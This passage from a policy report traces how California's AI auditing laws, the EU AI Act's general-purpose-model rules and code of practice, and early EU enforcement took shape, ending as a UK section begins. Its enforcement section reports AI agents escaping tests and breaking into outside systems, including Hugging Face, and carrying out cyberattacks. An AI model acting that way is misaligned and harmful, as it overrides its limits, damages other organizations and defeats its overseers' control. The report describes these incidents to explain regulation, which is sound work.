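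The analysis is especially useful for tracing the text because it prints the amendments beside the requests for them. For example, Senator Jerry McNerney agreed to give each house one appointment to the commission in response to Encode's request that legislators help choose the commissioners, most of whom the governor would have appointed. The change did not last. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a framework directed by the Government Operations Agency and does not mention a commission. Committee staff had suggested making the commission part of an existing agency to meet the Chamber's concerns, so the Chamber may have prompted this later change.

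Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. They require an auditor to register with the state, keep its reports for at least ten years and refuse work where a financial or personal interest would impair its judgement. If an auditor's employee was previously responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company, they must wait 12 months before working on it. The bills do not require developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out, although having one may help a developer in court if somebody sues over harm. The next day Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent audits of how safe companion chatbots are for children.

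McNerney says that his law "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the working group. This is partly true. The group recommended that independent outsiders evaluate models, and the law determines who is qualified to do so, but it leaves evaluation voluntary.

### Wider agreement or a narrower agenda?

People who credit the working group with widening agreement can point to Newsom, who vetoed one bill and signed the next, and to Anthropic, which moved from lukewarm approval to an endorsement. They can also cite New York, whose governor then imposed wording close to SB 53's on the RAISE Act, and Illinois, which used SB 53 as the base for a stronger law. The working group's report informed the passage of SB 53, according to a Reuters story that Business Standard republished as *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

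The votes suggest that this agreement was mostly outside the legislature. The Senate had passed SB 1047 32 to 1, by Longterm Wiki's count, nearly the same as the first vote on SB 53, and the final vote on SB 53 was less lopsided than either. Wiener needed a panel of experts to win over the governor, not his colleagues. He also had to offer Newsom a much weaker bill, so it is hard to say how much of Newsom's change of mind was due to the report.

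The opposite complaint is that the group reduced frontier safety to transparency. Its main recommendations don't include licensing, liability or a power to stop a model. Because the recommendations came from well-known scientists, politicians could more easily treat the omitted options as extreme. The best evidence is from New York, where a governor who wanted fewer duties could adopt a ready-made text that had expert support.

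But the group recommended more than transparency, and legislators removed the audits. Most of the narrowing had also happened before the group wrote anything. Wiener knew from Newsom's veto which clauses to avoid, and Newsom had asked the experts for an analysis of risks and "workable" guardrails. It is fair to criticize the group for accepting that starting point. A report that defended liability or shutdown duties might have made them harder to leave out, even if Newsom had ignored it.

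### A second panel with different instructions

Autumn 2026 provides a rough test, because Newsom convened another panel and asked it a different question. On 18 September, after AI agents had carried out a series of cyberattacks, he signed Executive Order N-9-26. It brought forward some deadlines in the two auditing laws by about a year and called for advice on stronger rules, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Five days later he named four advisers, none of whom had led the first panel: Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

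The Government Operations Agency wrote the report in consultation with these advisers and the state's emergency office. It appeared in mid-November, about eight weeks after Newsom named the panel. The first group took almost nine months and published a draft for comment. The announcements of the second report mention no public draft, so its process was probably less open.

The report includes many options missing from SB 53. The state would set baseline standards for developers, and licensed auditors would check them during training as well as after release. Developers would have to show that they could shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous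 of the evaluation group METR had told a Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them.

The proposed shutdown power goes further than SB 1047, which would have required developers to build an off switch but did not focus on officials using it. Officials could now order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Developers would have to comply immediately but could ask a court to suspend the order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it once the danger had passed. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading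 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The contrast between the two reports supports the view that the governor's instructions caused much of the narrowing in 2025, but does not prove it, because the attacks of 2026 would have changed many experts' advice whatever Newsom had asked for. He was also preparing for a widely expected presidential campaign. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy still preferred SB 1047, which she said had a more specific safety structure and required safeguards before training began. She was responding to the executive order in September, before the stronger November proposals.

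Cuéllar welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, but by then he was speaking for Anthropic. He had joined the trust that oversees the company's public mission in January 2026 and became the company's chief global affairs officer in August. He had helped write the state's list of options in 2025, and Anthropic now pays him to argue over the next one. Both appointments came after the first group had finished, so they are not evidence that Anthropic shaped that group's report.

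The proposals are not binding until legislators act, and they can introduce bills from 7 December. Wiener won't be among them because voters have elected him to Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He did not mention compulsory audits in that pledge.

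## European Union: how the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Union had a binding law on frontier models more than a year before any American state. The AI Act, which the European Parliament approved on 13 March 2024, includes a chapter on "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The original proposal had no such chapter. National governments and members of Parliament added it over two years, while companies tried to keep it out or lighten its duties.

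### The route of an EU law

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The Commission sends its draft to the Council, where the member governments sit, and to the directly elected European Parliament, and each amends it separately. The government holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, writes the Council's compromise texts. In Parliament, the lead drafters are rapporteurs, members whom the committees appoint to steer a text.

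Negotiators from all three institutions then settle a common version in closed meetings called trilogues, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. The negotiators work from a four-column table that sets the three institutions' positions beside the draft agreement, and they don't publish it during the talks. Most of the evidence about lobbying on the AI Act therefore comes from leaks and freedom-of-information requests. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, obtained many of the documents. They are valuable, but the group's conclusions need checking against the dates and the texts.

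### The expert group's red lines

In 2018 the Commission chose 52 people for a High-Level Expert Group on AI. It asked them to write ethics guidelines and help it prepare legislation, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM. Counting lobbying associations as well, industry had 26 seats, half the total. Ten members came from organizations that work on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four were experts in ethics.

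One of the four was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to list "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger said that industry members pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, of the consumer organization BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this, though EUobserver quotes her calling the group "very diverse". Industry's part in the deletion counts as established because two named members give similar accounts and the final guidelines contain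 neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

The group also cut a section on long-term risks, the part closest to frontier safety, down to a footnote. The section had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, objected most strongly and threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, Klöver and Fanta report. Floridi had extensive funding ties to large technology companies, according to EUobserver, but many researchers with no such ties also thought these risks unrealistic in 2019. Metzinger himself called them very unlikely.

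Several of the red lines returned in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned some social scoring and restricted facial recognition by the police, so industry's success over the wording lasted about two years. The proposal left out the long-term risks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Metzinger had also wanted limits on AI that people "can no longer understand and control". Negotiators did not seriously consider anything similar until 2023.

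### A law about uses, with no place for models

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, borrowed the method of EU product safety law and sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, required checks before sale for "high-risk" ones such as hiring or policing, and left most others alone. A model with no particular use fit none of these groups. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes recording that the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". This explanation is believable because the whole draft was organised around uses.

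Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, was the first to write general-purpose AI into the text, and did so to exempt it. Eighteen governments had sent written comments on the early articles, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Slovenia then drafted Article 52a, which excluded a general-purpose system from the Act unless someone gave it a high-risk use. Anyone who did so and sold the result would be responsible for meeting the Act's requirements.

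France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Its May text deleted Article 52a and gave some high-risk duties to developers of general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Developers would have checked their own compliance. The governments split over the idea, and companies attacked it. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to developers. Microsoft wrote to the next, Czech presidency that it saw no need for a special section. In September the US government called such duties "very burdensome" in a "non-paper", an unofficial position document, that it sent to the Czechs.

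The Czech presidency postponed the question. The position that the Council adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022 left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. Schyns estimated in February 2023 that this put the decision off for at least another year and a half. Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, but Council diplomats do not have to declare whom they meet, and Schyns concedes that this secrecy hides how it happened. The companies also got less than they had asked for, because the section stayed in.

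OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted this position. General-purpose AI had already been in the drafts for a year, but ChatGPT made members of Parliament less willing to wait.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had begun lobbying before most Europeans had heard of it. In September 2022 it sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published after a freedom-of-information request. The company wanted legislators to:

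- stop treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default,
- drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work,
- let developers update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and
- exempt minor uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting job descriptions.

Parliament's June 2023 position omitted the amendment and included an exemption much like the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the paper and that the Act had since "evolved substantially".

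Chander's claim looks too strong given the dates. OpenAI's paper had not persuaded the co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent it, they proposed a high-risk label for systems like ChatGPT that write complex texts without human oversight. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, and about two-thirds of such meetings in 2023 were with industry, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Axel Voss, a German conservative in Parliament, objected that the label would cover many harmless activities, and the right-of-centre groups had already proposed in 2022 to put most duties on companies that adapt a general-purpose system. Lobbying and the need for conservative votes probably defeated the label together. OpenAI's own influence is unclear because Google and Microsoft had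 asked for the same thing.

The rapporteurs replaced the label with a new Article 28b on "foundation models", a term from researchers at Stanford University. Developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before anyone had chosen a use for the model. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category, but Article 28b conflicted with the industry's main argument, that the law should regulate only how the technology was used.

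### The paper from Paris, Berlin and Rome

By October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were considering an extra tier for "very capable foundation models", whose developers would face regular vetting by independent auditors. Google asked governments to reject the tier. Microsoft argued in a paper dated 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable models. The press reported the plan four days later, so someone had probably told the company about the talks.

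France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Their resistance reportedly made Parliament's negotiators walk out of a meeting in November. On 18 November Reuters reported a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for developers large and small. Developers would have to produce model cards, which describe how a model works. There would be no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

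The governments gave two reasons. They opposed "un-tested norms", and they held that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. The first reason was fair in 2023, when researchers had few reliable ways to test a foundation model for dangerous abilities. The second is weaker, because a small company that builds a product on someone else's model would carry the legal duties even though it cannot inspect or repair the model. The European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, had advised its members along similar lines a year earlier, when large companies asked them to sign a letter against rules for general-purpose AI.

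The paper mattered because of the Council's voting rules. Blocking a law takes at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population between them, so they needed only one more country to block the Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales". About two months after its founding in April 2023, Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department that had drafted the Act. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that Macron had made an announcement based on something Polu had said the week before. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying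 papers, it asked the government to regulate applications rather than models, which is also the joint paper's central argument.

The most disputed figure is Cédric O, who was France's digital minister until May 2022 before becoming a co-founding adviser to Mistral. In office he said, "we need more regulation." In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies attacked the Act. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. French senators criticized his role at Mistral, and his shares in the company have reportedly earned him €23 million. Corporate Europe Observatory reports no finding that he broke the authority's conditions.

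O defended his position on its merits, writing that the rules for foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis, who founded Aleph Alpha, came close to claiming credit when he said that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line".

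France's record supports the case against Mistral. The French presidency had written duties for general-purpose developers in May 2022, at the end of O's time in office and a year before Mistral existed. France turned against such duties once they would bind a French company. But Macron and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, had their own reasons for wanting a European AI industry and needed little persuading to protect one. The two companies probably shaped the joint paper, though no official who worked on it has confirmed this.

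It is still unclear whether Mistral was also working for Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in the company in February 2024. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the large American companies had lobbied less towards the end of the talks, and asked whether the deal was already under way by then. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to look into the matter. The timing is suspicious, but the American companies could also have lobbied less because France was already making their argument.

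### What survived in December

Spain, which held the presidency by then, had to find a text that France, Germany, Italy and Parliament could all accept. Its draft of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set legal duties for every general-purpose model and more for models with "systemic risk". A model would be presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 operations or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers could show that they complied by following a code of practice.

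The last trilogue began on 6 December and lasted 37 hours, according to *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023), a statement by the commissioner who negotiated for the Commission. Negotiators provisionally agreed on foundation models in the first session. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out* describes the result as close to a Commission compromise that lay between Spain's tiers and the three governments' codes.

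Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give instructions to companies that build on the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers have only the last two duties. The developer of any model with systemic risk, open or closed, must also evaluate it, run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) and report serious incidents, as *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) sets out. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Spain's draft.

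The table rates the best explanation for each main result, on the same scale as in the New York case.

| Result | First text that contains it | Best explanation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers have duties | French draft, May 2022 | French presidency | Established |
| Duties apply to the model, whatever its use | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Benifei and Tudorache, after ChatGPT | Established |
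| No automatic high-risk label | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Conservative members and company lobbying | Likely |
| No vetting by independent auditors | Spanish draft, November 2023 | Opposition from France, Germany and Italy | Likely |
| Codes as a way to comply | Spanish draft, November 2023 | Commission and Spain, to win over the three governments | Likely |
| Presumption at 10^25 operations | December deal | Parliament's negotiators | Open |

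Corporate Europe Observatory considers the outcome a win for the large companies, because the negotiators deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. Hacker (2023), a law professor's statement on the deal, calls the duties for systemic-risk models "fairly comprehensive and good". The three-government paper's main proposal, to have no binding rules for these models, failed. But the paper is probably why the law includes codes and omits outside auditors. Legislators in New York and California later dropped outside audits from their bills too.

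The change to the threshold is harder to explain. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband (2023), complained that negotiators had tightened it in the last trilogue. Parliament's negotiators are the most likely source of the change, though no published document names them. Parliament had wanted duties for every foundation model, while France, Germany and Italy had no reason to ask for a stricter threshold. The association rejected training compute as a measure of risk. Hacker accepted it but thought even 10^25 was too high, since he knew of only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models above it. The EU threshold is still ten times stricter than the 10^26 that California and New York chose later.

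A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers use more computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks how the EU's new AI Office will spread its scarce staff across them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so training with slightly less computation may not exempt a developer from the duties.

The December deal left much of the practical detail to the codes of practice, including how developers should identify and respond to systemic risks. Spain's draft let the Commission invite developers to help write the codes, while civil society groups could "support the process". Mensch had already said the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets.

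## European Union: the AI Office and the code of practice

The AI Act's safety duties for models with systemic risk take up about a page. They don't specify which dangers a provider (a company that puts a model on the EU market) has to test for, who should run the tests or how much risk is too much. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that supply this detail.

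Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

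Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, and most of the dispute over frontier AI concerned that chapter.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office convened the process in July 2024, but 13 independent experts wrote the text. The Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Candidates had to apply by 25 August. The Office chose among them for expertise, experience and independence, and also looked for a balance of countries and of men and women.

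Three of the groups wrote the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies should manage risk internally. Rishi Bommasani, the first-named author of California's report, was a vice-chair of the fourth group, on transparency and copyright.

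About 1,000 people joined the plenary, the body that discussed the drafts. They came from companies, universities, campaign groups and rightsholders' organizations, and some represented member states. After each draft they could comment in a working-group meeting or, the European Commission said, in writing within two weeks. This let them respond to draft clauses, which people who commented on California's expert report could not do. But the working groups met online and were very large, so most members had to rely on written comments.

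Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. One took place before any text existed, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists it among the first draft's sources, alongside the general consultation.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. By then the European Commission had counted over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Fewer than 430 of the submissions had arrived when the first draft came out, so most submissions were probably about the drafts.

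The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the national governments, had the formal power to block the code by finding it inadequate. The Commission could then have written binding rules instead. The companies had an informal veto, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been nearly useless.

### What changed between the drafts

| | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
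|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Four, plus any others the provider identifies |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required, with two exceptions |
| Smaller providers | General principle of simpler compliance | Specific allowances, including help from the AI Office |

The four risks on the code's final list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first draft also included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, neither was on the compulsory list.

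Companies had an interest in a shorter list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". But the experts also had a legal reason to remove discrimination from the list. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a recruiter can discriminate with a much weaker one. That reason doesn't justify removing automated AI research, which only very capable models can do, although the final text still treats it as a capability that may create other risks. The reason for the shorter list is therefore rated "open" on the scale used for New York.

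The final code requires outside evaluation, although the Act's negotiators had dropped independent auditors. It exempts a provider if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. Comments on the first draft probably explain the second exception. The European Commission reported with the second draft that people had stressed the need to develop the "ecosystems" for managing AI risk, which would include firms able to do this testing. Trade associations in California cited the same shortage of evaluators as a reason to have no audit requirement, but the European experts kept the requirement and excused a provider only while the shortage lasted.

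The same announcement lists proportionality to a provider's size among the main concerns of the second draft, so the allowances for smaller firms likely came from the first round of comments. These allowances reduce safety only slightly because few small firms train models above 10^25 operations. Mistral AI and other European start-ups that might train such models were the most likely to benefit.

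A less visible change made the code harder to enforce. The second draft attached key performance indicators, or measurable targets, to many of its commitments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them, which makes it easier for a company and the AI Office to disagree about whether an evaluation was good enough. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk also fell, from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final chapter, partly through merging and tidying. Company pressure is a likely cause of the indicators' removal, since Meta's paper and the meetings on the second draft came just before it, though a desire for a shorter, clearer text could have led to the same edit.

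The four months after the third draft are the hardest to trace because the experts published nothing between March and July. In April the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 30 June 2025) says that the Commission gave a small number of leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. If this is right, those companies could argue over wording that the other thousand participants had not seen.

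### Too much access, or too little

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, criticized the drafting process in April 2025. Using interviews and lobbying papers, they argued that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). The European Writers' Council agreed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Its authors' organizations had taken part in the drafting, so the complaint did not come only from professional critics of lobbying.

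In June the two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They also complained that the Commission had not answered their criticism from April (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

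In their letter with the third draft, the chairs had written that they tried to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". This sentence, which they had also used in November 2024, described their intention. It was not a response to the groups' report, which came out seven weeks after the third draft.

Others thought the companies had too small a part. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, calculated that providers made up only about 4% of the participants, or roughly 40 of 1,000. It argued that they deserved a more prominent role because they understood the technology and would have to follow the code. It also questioned whether the chairs would take enough account of the providers' practical experience.

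The 4% figure is a poor measure of influence. Forty organizations with their own workshops can get more of a chair's attention than several hundred that share a video call. The Act encouraged this arrangement by keeping the lesser role that Spain's draft had given civil society. The Commission announced the workshops, so the providers' extra access is established. Their influence on the text was mixed. The indicators were removed and the risk list was shortened, but the requirement for outside evaluation remained.

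The companies objected mainly to the content. In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act and said the code went beyond the law, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already called the code unworkable. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." In practice, signatories got something close to a grace period, because the European Commission promised not to reproach them for failing to carry out every commitment immediately and could not fine anyone until August 2026.

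The Commission answered the companies' charge that the code exceeded the law by saying that a voluntary code creates no obligations, which is legally correct. But in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters that the Act requires the use of external experts to test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing, while the code normally requires external testers. Virkkunen's remark is therefore good evidence for the companies' charge.

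The Commission could reply that the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and that outside testing is now part of the state of the art. But a provider that didn't sign the code would still be judged by a standard it had refused. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His law firm represents providers, but here he is describing the regulator's expectations, not complaining about them.

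### Who signed

Twenty-one companies had signed the whole code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs had also signed the July letter asking for a delay, so signing the code is weak evidence that a company likes it.

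Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not among the signatories either.

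The list of signatories had 28 names in April. Eight small firms have since left it and one has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures, which make little difference to frontier safety because all the largest signatories stayed.

Signatories have a continuing role in how officials apply the code, through a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Only providers can sign the code, so the campaign groups and academics who commented on the drafts cannot join the taskforce as signatories. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and the taskforce will give signatories an early advantage in those reviews.

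### The scientific panel and the national governments

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed two bodies to advise on enforcing the AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and concentrates on general-purpose models. Its members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Advisory Forum represents commercial and non-commercial interests and has one co-chair for each.

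The scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of the panel's members support the request. The AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel cannot force action on the risks it raises. Panel members may not work for a provider during their two-year terms, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

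The Commission needed national governments to approve the rules that set up the panel, and the governments used this power to obtain quotas for its membership. Every member state gets at least one expert if it has a suitable candidate, and 80% of the seats go to people from the EU and its close partners, such as Norway. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that very small countries could each supply a specialist in frontier models and wanted the Commission to look for world-class researchers instead. Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the conservative who opposed a high-risk label for ChatGPT, so campaigners for strict rules weren't the only people calling for stronger expertise.

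His objection is reasonable, since knowledge of frontier models is concentrated in a few countries, two of them outside the EU. But the quotas make it harder for one national group or circle of friends to dominate the advice.

The AI Board, which represents national governments, approved the code as adequate together with the Commission. It held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 under the Irish presidency of the Council. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board then changed its rules to elect a chair for two years. Until now the chair has changed with the Council presidency, which left each chair little time to learn a fast-changing subject.

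### The first use of the enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a provider to correct a problem. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

The first formal requests for information went out within the month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm deals with the AI Office on behalf of providers.

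Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor a model after release.

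The Commission sent the requests with guidance on how an outside evaluation should be done. Writing this guidance was another small round of drafting. The code's plenary had spent months discussing when a provider needed outside evaluators, but nobody has described a public consultation on the guidance.

The hardest case is the summer's escapes, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies told the Commission before the public knew. Both also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

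On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the incident reports that the Act requires cannot solve that problem.

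The AI Office may also lack the legal power to punish the companies. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers escapes from a test. But the Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from both development and use. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of that risk assessment.

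The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a model can do as much damage from inside a laboratory as after its release. The companies would have a stronger defence for a model they had never sold in Europe than for one already on the market. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission declined to say which of the versions were available in the EU when asked in September.

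The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined any provider under these rules.

Campaigners want the EU to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which three organizations and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims. The Commission has begun to build its own secure test environments and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model evaluations.

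Outsiders have few ways to start a case themselves. The AI Office's anonymous whistleblowing tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and another channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties. A member of the public who believes a frontier developer has skipped a safety test therefore has to persuade an insider, a business customer or a journalist to raise it.

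## United Kingdom: the technology ministry, the security institute and the delayed bill

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. Labour promised one before it won the July 2024 election. Since then the country has had two prime ministers and two technology secretaries, but the government has not published a draft. Britain has one of the world's best-funded AI safety institutes, whose staff can tell ministers in detail what the models can do.

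### Who does what

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set up in 2023, ran AI policy and would have written the bill. The prime minister and the cabinet committee that plans the government's legislation decide which bills get time in Parliament, so they could block the bill without a vote on its contents. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI models but has no power to give developers orders.

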